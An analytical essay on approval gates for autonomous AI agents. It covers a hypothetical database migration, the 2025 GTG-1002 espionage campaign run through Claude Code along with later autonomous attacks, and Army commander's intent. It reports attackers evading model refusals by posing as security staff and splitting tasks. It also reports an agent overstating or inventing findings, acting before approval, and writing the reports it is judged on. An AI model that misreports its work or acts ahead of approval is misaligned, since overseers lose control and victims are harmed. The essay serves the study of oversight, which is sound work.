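# Sparse human approval gates for autonomous agents: how much control remains when people approve only the phases of a task

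## What it means to approve only the phases of a task

In sparse gating, a person approves an autonomous AI agent's move from each stage of a task to the next and leaves the steps within each stage to the agent. Companies that sell coding agents now offer versions of this as an ordinary feature, because agents can work for hours and take far more steps than anyone could check.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as reading files, running commands, changing records and sending messages. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a cycle in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a human. An agent's action takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until somebody uses it. The principal is the person or body that the agent acts for and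 that holds the power to approve. Both terms also apply to older arrangements in which the agent was a human subordinate, such as an officer acting on a government's authority.

### A database move in four phases

Suppose a retailer wants to move its customer database, two million records collected over fifteen years, to a new server. The head of operations splits the job into four phases and gives it to an agent.

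1. **Survey.** The agent reads the old database and lists its tables, the programs that depend on them and the faults in the data.
2. **Plan.** It works out where each field will go, what to do with duplicate or damaged records, and in what order to move things.
3. **Trial run.** It copies the records into a test version of the new database and checks the result.
4. **Switch-over.** It freezes the old database, copies the latest changes, points the website and the warehouse at the new one, and deletes the old one.

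After each of the first three phases, the work stops at an approval gate until the head of operations allows it to continue. A phase is the work between gates, and it contains many actions that no human approves individually. If the whole job takes four thousand actions, the head of operations makes only three decisions to cover all of them.

The head of operations bases those decisions on a gate report, meaning whatever the approver gets to see at the gate. The agent whose work is under review usually writes it. At the third gate, the agent might report in one page that it copied every table, no duplicates remain, all checks passed and the switch-over will take forty minutes. But around action 1,870, the agent had decided to treat any two customers with the same surname, address and date of birth as duplicates and merge them, a rule that also merges twins who live together. Each line of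 the report is accurate as far as the agent's checks go, but nothing in it would prompt the head of operations to ask about twins.

Engineers used approval gates long before AI agents existed. NASA, the US space agency, separates the phases of a project with Key Decision Points, at which a named authority decides "go" or "no-go". With coding agents, the usual gate is the plan. In Anthropic's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out. According to xAI's *Plan mode*, the manual for a rival product, the plan review stays in place even when the user has set the agent to approve everything else automatically. A second check often comes at the end of the work. Anthropic's *Plan mode* describes engineers who approve a plan, let the agent make each change without asking, and then review the finished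 work after a long session.

### The alternatives

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software built around AI models, frames the design question as where to put the gates and how much autonomy to grant between them. Sparse gating is one answer. The others differ in what a human can see and what they can stop.

| Arrangement | What a human sees | What a human can stop |
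|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Each consequential action, one at a time | That action, before it happens |
| Watching and interrupting | The work as it goes past | Whatever has not yet happened when the watcher reacts |
| Automatic checks | The actions that a rule flags | Flagged actions; the software blocks some by itself |
| Review after the fact | The result and the logs | Further use of the result |
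| Sparse gating | A gate report, at a few points | The whole of the next phase |

Per-action approval offers the most protection in theory. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, say it provides a strong guarantee, because every sensitive action waits for consent, but also imposes the heaviest burden of any method they compare. Asking a coding agent to reorganise a login system can set off dozens of requests, one for each file write, command and outside call. In the retailer's case, a person would at least be shown the merge rule, but it would be one line of code among thousands, and that person would have been clicking "approve" for hours.

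Watching has a different weakness, which is that people may react too slowly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and cyber agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends live monitoring with the means to interrupt, but warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. At full speed, the merge would probably finish before someone watching could stop it.

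Automatic checks are not affected by fatigue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a common design in which the software first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a human. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example, a system for running scientific computations. Its agents edit files in the user's own project folders freely but must always ask before submitting a computation. They must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change the agent's own permission settings. This second rule matters for every kind of gate, since a gate gives the principal very little control if the agent can change it. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw. A rule that the agent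 must ask before deleting a table is easy to write, while a rule that protects twins requires someone to have thought of them.

Most real systems mix these methods. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a human approves every action. At the second, the agent asks before significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, it asks only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database. At the fourth, it does not ask at all, though someone may audit the work later. These levels tie approval to how serious an action is, while sparse gating ties it to the job's progress, so a serious action can go ahead without its own approval. For example, once the head of operations has approved the switch-over, an agent under pure sparse gating can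 delete the old database without further permission, even if the new one started malfunctioning ten minutes earlier. A sensible retailer would add a separate approval for the deletion.

Someone also has to decide when a gate is due. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want system designers or operators to decide this, never the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which calls the human's role at its fourth level "approver", notes that it may be hard for an agent to work out reliably which actions are consequential. Phase gates partly avoid this problem because the principal names the stopping points beforehand. But the agent still reports when a phase is over, and it could do some of the switch-over's work during the trial run without recognising it.

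### What an approver can do at a gate

The word "approval" covers several powers, and an approver may hold some without the others.

The least power a gate can give the head of operations is to learn from a report what has happened, even if she can do nothing about it. The next is to veto the following phase so that it does not begin. She may also be able to redirect the job without stopping it, for instance by telling the agent to leave possible duplicates alone and list them for a clerk. And she may be able to undo what the agent did in the phase just ended.

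At NASA's decision points, the authority can do more than approve or reject a project. It can let the project proceed on condition that it removes certain faults within an agreed time, send it back to try again, or terminate it. For AI agents, IMDA similarly distinguishes between simple access requests, which a person can just approve or reject, and plans, which a person may do better to edit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends in its companion report on agents that operators be able to "pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act likewise requires that people be able to interrupt AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, and override or reverse their output. Sparse gating alone gives people these powers only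 at the gates. Stopping an agent mid-phase requires a separate stop control and someone watching who knows when to use it.

The power to undo an action is the one most often missing, and its absence affects how much control the other three give. Suppose that during the trial run the agent tests the new mail system by sending a password-reset message to every customer. At the third gate, the agent mentions the test in its report and asks for approval to continue. The head of operations can refuse the switch-over, but the messages are already in two million inboxes. The request may have an "approve" button, and the log may name her as the person who approved, but she has only been notified about the messages and has no control over them.

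*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls the two cases hard and soft gates. At a hard gate, the agent must wait for approval. At a soft gate, it proceeds, and the user receives a notice and can undo the action. The distinction is useful, but it depends on sorting actions correctly, and people disagree about how to do that. The handbook puts sending an email behind a soft gate because it considers the action recoverable. IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible, along with permanent deletion and payment. IMDA seems clearly right, at least once the email has left the company.

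A gate also needs a rule for when the approver doesn't answer. If the head of operations is on a flight when the trial run ends, the agent can wait, or it can treat the lack of an answer as consent. In the second case, the gate no longer requires approval and only gives people notice before the agent continues. IMDA advises denying by default when the human can't be reached.

### Why long tasks end up with few gates

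*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions and actions needed to complete it. The tasks that agents can finish, measured by the time a human would need, have grown longer at a roughly exponential rate, while human attention has not grown. If checking one action takes thirty seconds, checking forty takes twenty minutes and checking four thousand takes more than thirty-three hours. That is most of a working week spent on a job the retailer handed over to save time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* concludes that approving each action becomes impossible as chains of action lengthen.

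Even people with time to review every action stop paying close attention after enough requests, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. So a principal who keeps per-action approval on a long task may click approve four thousand times and still scrutinize the work less than they would have in three careful readings. Anthropic also argues for approving plans on the grounds that users tend to want to exercise judgement most over the overall strategy. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that they judge plans well.

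Gates also tend to disappear once a system is running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that designers consider no longer asking for approval of any type of action that users always approve. IMDA, however, treats a very low rate of rejections or changes as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Two hundred approvals in a row could come from a very good agent or from an approver who has stopped reading, and telling which requires an outside check on the work itself.

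With fewer gates, each gate report matters more. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear, and to state the risk without long logs or raw data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests showing the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change, and how to undo it. This is sensible for one action, but when a phase contains a thousand actions, the agent normally chooses which ten to mention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend independent monitoring that compares agents' reports with system logs. The retailer could do the same on a small scale by having a clerk check fifty randomly chosen merged records.

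### Four questions for any gate

The same four questions apply whether the agent is a piece of software or an air force general.

1. **What did the approver decide?** Approving "the migration" is vaguer than approving a written plan with a rule for duplicates in it, and people later disagree about what a vague approval covered.
2. **What did the approver see?** This means the gate report, who wrote it, and anything the approver had from another source.
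3. **What happened between the gates?** The agent makes most of its choices there. A principal can try to shape them in advance by stating the purpose of the task, which armies call commander's intent.
4. **Who caught what, and what did everyone miss?** If a customer's complaint reveals the merged twins, the error came to light, but the gate did not catch it.

The answer to the last question should include names because people can easily credit a gate with catching a fault that an automatic test, a suspicious colleague or an outsider found. The approver may only have signed the correction.

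### Whose gate it is

The retailer is a benign principal, one whose aims are lawful and acceptable to the people affected. A thief who has stolen a password to the same database could use the same four phases. The agent would survey the tables, plan which records to take, copy a few hundred to see whether an alarm goes off, and then take the rest. The thief would read a gate report after each phase. Before the last phase, he might notice that the agent is about to exceed a download limit and tell it to go slower. This would be good oversight by any technical standard, since an attentive human caught an error and redirected the agent in time, but it would also make the theft more likely to succeed.

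The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that malicious actors already use AI models in their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools, so the example of the thief is realistic. An approval gate lets whoever holds it direct the agent, whatever their aims. When the approver is malicious, better gate reports and closer attention do harm, and the victims may be better off if the approver carelessly approves a botched phase.

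In both stories, the customers are third parties who are affected by the agent's work but have no say at the gate. The honest retailer has reasons to care about them, since merged accounts lead to complaints and perhaps a regulator's attention. But the head of operations checks for what the company would mind, so she can approve work that harms only customers without acting in bad faith. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* acknowledges a similar limit in its own ten principles for managing agents, since a system could satisfy all of them and still leave risks that spread to people uninvolved in its operation. Against the thief, the customers have to rely on someone outside the arrangement, such as the retailer's security staff or the company whose model the thief is using.

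## A state-sponsored hacking campaign run through Claude, 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Over the next ten days, the company uncovered an espionage campaign in which the agent did most of the work and humans decided at a few points whether it could continue. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Almost all public information about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how people interpreted it.

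The group attacked about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, which is the hands-on work of finding a way in, moving through the network and collecting data. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anthropic says humans were involved at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. If each target counts as one campaign, humans made at most 120 to 180 of these decisions, and probably far fewer, since most of the attacks failed early. The agent made thousands of requests during its peak activity alone.

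### What the humans approved

People did a good deal of work before the first gate. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part of the system was the software framework that ran the agent, which people had to build. Once it existed, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

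After that, Anthropic names three decisions that the humans kept for themselves:

1. **Whether to break in.** The agent studied a target's systems and reported what it had found. A human then approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the stage at which the agent uses a weakness to get inside.
2. **Whether to use stolen credentials.** A human reviewed the passwords and other credentials that the agent had collected and authorised it to go further into the network with them. Particularly sensitive systems needed their own authorisation.
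3. **What data to take and keep.** A human made the final decision about how much to remove from the victim's systems and what to retain.

Anthropic does not explain how these add up to four to six. Choosing the target would be a fourth decision, and giving permission for sensitive systems would be a fifth.

The agent did everything else between the gates. It worked out which credentials opened which systems, looked for the most valuable databases, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes throughout the operation, so the humans could resume after a break or hand the work to a colleague. Here too, the agent wrote the reports that people used to review its work at the gates.

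It is less clear how strictly the gates were enforced. Klein says that after the first survey of a target, the agent did not go on to the next step until a human had reviewed the results. But Anthropic also writes that the framework moved from phase to phase autonomously. Most likely, the software put the tasks in order and paused at certain points for a person. The group's schedule fits this explanation. CyberScoop reports that the operators worked mostly from nine to six and took weekends off, whereas an agent that needed no approval could have kept working outside those hours.

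### Minutes of review for hours of work

Anthropic gives timings for two stretches of work. In the first, the agent found a weakness, broke in and explored the system, while a human reviewed its findings and approved the break-in. In the second, the agent extracted data from a database, and a human reviewed the results. The last two columns show the human's share of the total time, first for the shortest review and shortest run, then for the longest of each.

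| Work | Agent's time | Human's time | Human share, short run | Human share, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0% | 5.3% |

The human share is therefore about 3 to 5 percent. This assumes that longer runs had longer reviews, which is reasonable because a longer run usually leaves more to read. The share would reach 14 percent in both examples if the longest reviews had gone with the shortest runs, and would fall to about 1 percent if the shortest reviews had gone with the longest runs.

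Anthropic estimates that humans contributed "10 to 20 percent of total effort", which is several times higher. The company does not define effort. It may have included work outside these two examples, such as choosing targets and writing the agent's instructions, or it may simply have subtracted the agent's 80 to 90 percent from 100. Neither figure seems to include building the framework. If either did, the human share would be very large for the first target and would shrink with each later one.

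Based on these timings, one person who did nothing but review could keep between 19 and 31 runs going at once. Anthropic doesn't say how many operators there were, but Klein thinks the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, and that the operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically".

### Approving a theft after the download

The order of events in the data-extraction example matters more than the timings. The agent logs in with stolen credentials, copies account details, creates a hidden account for later access, and downloads the complete results "to local system". It then sorts the material and writes a summary. The human reviews the findings and approves the "final exfiltration targets", meaning the data to be taken out, only after the agent has done all this.

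If the local system was a machine the attackers controlled, the data had already left the victim's network before anyone approved its removal. Anthropic may instead mean a machine inside the victim's network where the agent first gathered the data, in which case the human still decided whether it got out. The first reading seems more natural, since the agent went on to analyse all of the data.

On that reading, the human approver could still decide what to keep, what to pass on to other teams and whether to send the agent back for more, all of which matter to an intelligence service. But a refusal would have done very little for the victim, because the attackers already had the data. As with the retailer's password-reset messages, the human learned of the act too late to prevent it. Nothing in the example suggests that anyone approved the hidden account beforehand either.

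The earlier gate had a milder version of this problem. The agent confirmed that its method of entry would work before it asked the human to approve the break-in, so it had already done part of the next phase.

### What the attackers got from their gates

The gates let the attackers keep the choices that mattered most to them. They picked the target organisations, decided which break-ins were worth attempting, and could stop the agent before it entered a system where discovery would be damaging. A state agency has political reasons to want people to make those decisions, whatever it thinks of the agent's technical skill.

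The attackers also had to check everything Claude claimed to have found. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made things up. For example, Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It is hard to say how much of this checking happened at the gates. A person who spends two minutes reading a report cannot tell a working password from an invented one. Someone has to try the password, and the agent's next step would usually do that anyway and fail if the password were false. False claims about a document's value are more dangerous to the attackers because no later step exposes them. To catch them, someone who knows the subject has to read the document itself. Anthropic does not report how many false findings the humans caught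 or missed.

The attackers could also tolerate more mistakes than most principals can. GTG-1002 had about thirty targets and failed against most of them, but still succeeded against a handful. A retailer has one customer database, and a botched migration is a disaster. A few quick reviews may have been enough for GTG-1002, but that doesn't show they would be enough for the retailer.

### The dispute over "80–90 percent"

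Critics soon questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. SmartBrief's *The agentic shift* presents the bluntest objection, that counting the AI's requests gives a misleading measure of autonomy because the AI did the routine scanning while humans supplied "100% of the strategic intent" and made the critical decisions. SmartBrief credits this argument to a blog of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, but the attribution is doubtful. The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025), a collection of comments on the case from the institute's outlet, does not contain the argument, and The Strategist's *China’s AI use for cyber espionage shifts cyber focus* (2025) accepts the 80 to 90 percent figure.

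The objection is a good one. Anthropic says it based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but a single scan can generate a thousand requests without involving any interesting decisions. The day after publication, the company also corrected its claim about speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

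Other specialists reached similar conclusions. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, calls the operation "a hybrid model" and doubts the 90 percent figure, because chaining complex phases without human validation is still difficult. Security Affairs' *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons* argues that attackers still have to handle strategy, escalation and decisions about removing data. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted that outsiders did not know how often humans had to intervene or how reliable the agent's output was. Without that information, it is hard to judge the gates. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces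 that others could check. Klein replied that the company was sharing these privately.

Anthropic's defenders think the critics overlook how far the AI directed the sequence of attacks. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that this was the novelty and that the attacks themselves were trivial. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, the company later compared the campaign with a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and found 30 techniques, about as many as for plenty of medium-risk attackers. The catalogue had no entry for an agent that decides what to do next and then does it, so a count can understate autonomy as well as overstate it.

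The critics are right that doing 80 to 90 percent of the work does not mean having 80 to 90 percent of the control. But supplying "100% of the strategic intent" is weak evidence of control, because anyone who delegates a job does that. The retailer's head of operations supplied all the strategic intent for the database move, and the agent still merged the twins. The claim that humans made every critical decision also goes too far. The agent judged which systems looked valuable and which of the stolen data mattered, and those judgements determined what the humans saw when they gave approval.

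In The Strategist's collection, Ganna Pogrebna asks who committed the attack if an AI carried out most of it under a false premise. The approval gates make this easier to answer because people chose the victims, authorised the break-ins and decided what to do with the data. They are therefore responsible for the attack, including the steps they never saw.

### Whether later campaigns used fewer gates

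GTG-1002's way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Humans generally still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but there is less evidence that they approved the steps in between.

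The clearest example is a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020. In one of the criminal's systems, agents looked for and exploited weaknesses in a single process without human supervision, which removed the approval that had separated reconnaissance from breaking in. In the criminal's second system, a human set the limits for each target, so the choice of how much human control to keep seems to have depended on the job.

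Two espionage groups involved people at other points in their work. A Russian group, GTG-20006, automated most of its operations, and in its phishing campaigns people stepped in mainly to revise the agents' standing instructions. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had agents that kept collecting material and researching weaknesses while their owners were away, though its members took part directly once an intrusion was under way. Anthropic also describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective who often did not understand the systems their agents were inside. An extra approval gate would have added little there, because the person approving could not have judged the agent's report.

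In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign with even fewer signs of human involvement. A Chinese-speaking hacker gave an initial task to an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and the logs Unit 42 recovered from one session in May contained no further human input. When its first approach failed, the agent surveyed ten families of software, chose a more promising one, picked new targets and tried again. In the GTG-1002 campaign, a human would have approved the move to exploitation.

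The autonomous attack compromised no targets, while the same hacker's manual operations took data from three organisations and gained control of software on eleven systems. This is some evidence that human involvement still helped attackers in 2026, but it comes from one hacker, whose manual and autonomous attacks used different methods against different targets. Unit 42 considers the autonomous attack a narrow failure, because the way its targets were configured protected them.

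A campaign against Taiwan in July 2026 was far more successful. Dream, an Israeli security firm, found about 1,400 of the attackers' working files and reconstructed a system that ran up to eight agents at a time. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes twelve attack waves over roughly four days. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

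The system also did the checking that GTG-1002's operators had needed to do themselves. It put its findings through six rounds of verification and threw out seven false ones, including a supposed weakness that was actually a mail server timing out. If this account is right, one of the main practical reasons for attackers to keep a human approval gate is getting weaker. Dream's count of seven cannot include mistakes that neither the agents nor Dream noticed.

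People also disagree about how autonomous this campaign was. Dream calls it "near-autonomous" and, in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, says it could adapt without human intervention, though only after people had carefully set it up. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs more cautiously describes "a hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional operations, as quoted in Liu's CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, thinks that humans selected the initial targets and objectives. Files written by agents are better evidence of what the agents did than of what a person watching them decided, so the absence of approvals in an archive does not prove that nobody gave any.

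Attacks seem to have fewer approval gates than before, mostly because hackers have dropped approvals in the middle of an attack. The size of the change is uncertain because the best-documented cases are not typical. Unit 42 could study its hacker only because the agent, told to start a file server, started it in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's whole workspace to the internet. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* describes another campaign that researchers discovered through files on the attackers' open server. Hackers who supervise their agents closely are less likely to make such mistakes, so their attacks are less likely to be documented.

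### What restrained the attackers

GTG-1002's approval gates did not protect the victims, because the operators who controlled them wanted the attacks to succeed. An operator might have called off a break-in for fear of being noticed, but any benefit to the target would have been accidental. The restraints that did help the targets came from outside the approval process.

The first was the model itself, which Anthropic trains to refuse harmful work. The operators got past this by posing as security professionals and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Even when refusals don't stop an attack, they slow the attacker down and leave a record of the attempts. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from an account it believes was linked to the hacker, and that it disabled the account because the attempts continued.

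The second was the company running the model. Anthropic could see patterns across accounts that were not visible in any single task, and the sustained attack eventually triggered its detection systems. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse. A ban is a real stop control because it works in the middle of a phase and the attacker cannot overrule it.

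But it came too late for the organisations that GTG-1002 had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and banning an account doesn't remove access that others already have. Attackers have also found ways around bans. In 2026 Anthropic reported a month-long political hacking campaign that ran entirely on access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Others can use models whose providers impose fewer restrictions, as the hacker Unit 42 described did, or run open models that no provider supervises.

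Victims can still defend themselves without knowing who approves the agents' actions. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the 2025 campaign used AI to exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and did not make strong security obsolete. The agents in Taiwan also relied on familiar weaknesses, including predictable passwords. Fixing these weaknesses would have stopped much of what the agents did.

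A government that runs such agents could also involve outsiders in the decision before an attack begins. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes this for a planned US programme in which private companies would carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Senior officials would certify each AI system, congressional committees would be told of every certification decision, and tamper-proof logs would allow later review. The proposal would also narrow the list of permitted targets and add a way to shut the agents down. These measures would make the approvers accountable to others, though a foreign intelligence service has no reason to adopt them.

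## Commander's intent, and a test of it in four US Army battalions

A principal who cannot watch the work between gates can at least explain its purpose beforehand. Armies have long depended on this, because a commander with a dozen units and unreliable radios cannot approve each unit's next action. Instead, the commander states a purpose, called the commander's intent, and relies on subordinates to serve it when the plan stops making sense.

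Mission command is the US military's name for the wider approach, in which subordinates decide how to reach the goal. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Military Review, 2000), Lawrence Shattuck tested how well the approach worked in four Army battalions. Subordinates did what their commander wanted between a third and just over half of the time, depending on how strictly one counts.

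### From Prussia to the US Army

The idea comes from Prussia, where reformers rebuilt the army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces American doctrine to the method that grew out of those reforms, Auftragstaktik, or "mission tactics". A commander gave a subordinate a goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit. The subordinate planned the rest and had to adapt when the situation changed, even if that meant going against earlier instructions.

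Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was certain to hold past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also thought that commanders gained little by constantly intervening, because they took over other people's work and soon had more than they could do. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888.

Commander's intent entered the US Army's main operations manual under that name in 1982. The military had centralised its decisions during the 1970s, and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 suggested that commanders on the scene needed more authority. But *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 history by Patterson, finds the idea in the Army's first formal doctrine, published in 1905, whose standard order included a paragraph for the "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". It is therefore more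 accurate to say, as Ryan does in the 1997 study *Initiative and Intent*, that intent "regained prominence" in 1982.

In the 1905 version, commanders of large formations posted staff officers at key points on the battlefield, a practice that later versions dropped. These officers knew the commander's plans and could issue new orders in the commander's name as the situation changed. The principal of an AI agent could similarly place human reviewers in the middle of a phase, though this would require much of the labour that sparse gating saves.

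Ryan also distinguishes intent, the broad aim of an operation, from intentions, the plan for achieving it. The Army's manuals have often confused the two. In the retailer's database move, "copy the tables in this order and remove duplicates" describes intentions, while "after the move, every customer can log in and find their own orders" describes intent. An agent that checked its merge rule against the intent would have had some chance of noticing the problem with twins, whereas the instruction to remove duplicates would only have given it more reason to merge them.

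### What makes loose control workable

An intent statement gives the purpose of an operation and its end state, the conditions that should exist when it is over. It may also list a few key tasks, such as holding certain ground. The U.S. Army wants commanders to write the statement themselves and, if possible, deliver it in person so that people can ask questions. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The Army advises that a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

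Commander's intent is paired with mission orders, which specify results and leave the method to the subordinate. How much they leave open depends on the phase. Landing troops by helicopter takes exact timing, so the orders for it are detailed, while the plan for the fighting afterwards can be looser. A principal can vary control over an AI agent in the same way. The retailer, for example, has good reason to control the switch-over tightly and give the agent more freedom in the survey.

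All this depends on trust in both directions. Commanders give more authority to people who have shown competence, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect the commander to stand by them after an honest mistake. Training together gives both sides a common vocabulary. Ryan adds that rehearsals and shared experience let commanders show what they would want in situations no order covers.

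The part of the doctrine most like an approval gate is the backbrief, in which a subordinate explains their own plan to the commander before acting. Ulysses S. Grant asked for something like it in April 1864, when he told William T. Sherman to break up a Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but wanted to see a plan as early as possible. In a reply dated six days after Grant's letter, Sherman set out his plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant had not put it that way, so the promise was much better evidence than a list of planned marches that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the larger one.

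Commanders also reserve some decisions for themselves, much as the GTG-1002 hackers did. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they still have to check on their subordinates and answer for what those subordinates do.

The Army wants subordinates, as far as possible, to "report what they intend to do and then execute" unless the commander forbids it. When they are unsure whether to make contact or seize a passing opportunity, they should act, provided the action fits the commander's intent. Silence therefore counts as consent, a rule that would be dangerous to copy for AI agents without thinking. IMDA advises that an agent should treat silence as a refusal. Both rules make sense in their own settings, because an army may lose a battle while it waits for permission, whereas a retailer that pauses a migration overnight is only delayed by a night.

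### How uneven written intent is

The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Officers at two Army schools also disagreed about what the statement should contain. Some said it had two elements and others said five, and some wanted a structured process while others wanted something informal.

The main problem with an intent statement may be missing reasons rather than length. A brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center in California took pride in a long written statement that listed where each unit should go and what it should do there. A unit that could not carry out its listed task had therefore failed to meet the intent, so the statement gave no help in the situation it was meant for. When a battalion commander later asked for clarification, the brigade commander pointed to one task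 and said that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. That offhand answer was probably the better intent statement, because a battalion that knows the reason for its task can look for another way to open the route.

People who write instructions for AI agents can easily make the brigade commander's mistake, because a page of steps feels thorough even when it leaves out their purpose.

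### Shattuck's test

Shattuck worked with two armour battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron, all on active duty. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought it was an exercise in writing orders.

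An investigator read all the orders and invented two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their own missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. An AI agent that finishes a phase early faces a similar choice. Shattuck judged that the intent statements contained enough information to respond to both reports.

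The battalion commanders first said how they expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then responded, and the battalion commanders judged whether the responses matched their intent. With sixteen company commanders and two reports each, there were 32 episodes.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 responses. But in three of these, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right action by coincidence. In three others, the battalion commander had wanted a substantially different response but accepted the one given because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

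| What counts as a match | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every response the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% |
| Leaving out the three coincidences | 14 | 44% |
| Also leaving out the three substantially different responses | 11 | 34% |

Shattuck's strictest figure, 34 percent, may be too strict. In mission command, agreement on the outcome matters more than agreement on the method, so a subordinate who reaches the same end in a different way has followed the doctrine. But a commander who has just heard a sensible-sounding answer may accept it too quickly. The middle figure of 44 percent seems a fair compromise, though either of the others is defensible.

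The sample is also small, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval around the strict figure runs from 20 to 52 percent. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 32 episodes as independent when they came from only sixteen people in four battalions. One commander's poor intent statement could have spoiled eight episodes.

### The plans had already been through a backbrief

Few people who oversee AI agents will have an approval gate as good as this one. Each plan covered one company. Its author had spent a week on it and presented it in person to a more senior officer in the same line of work, who had written the order it was based on. Shattuck doesn't report what the battalion commanders corrected at these briefings, but even after them, the commanders rejected 15 of the 32 responses to events that departed from the plan.

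In a backbrief, a commander and a subordinate can find out whether they agree about a plan. The commander learns much less about what the subordinate will do when the plan fails, unless the commander asks. Similarly, a coding agent's plan may be excellent and still give the user no idea what the agent will do when a test it relied on turns out to be broken.

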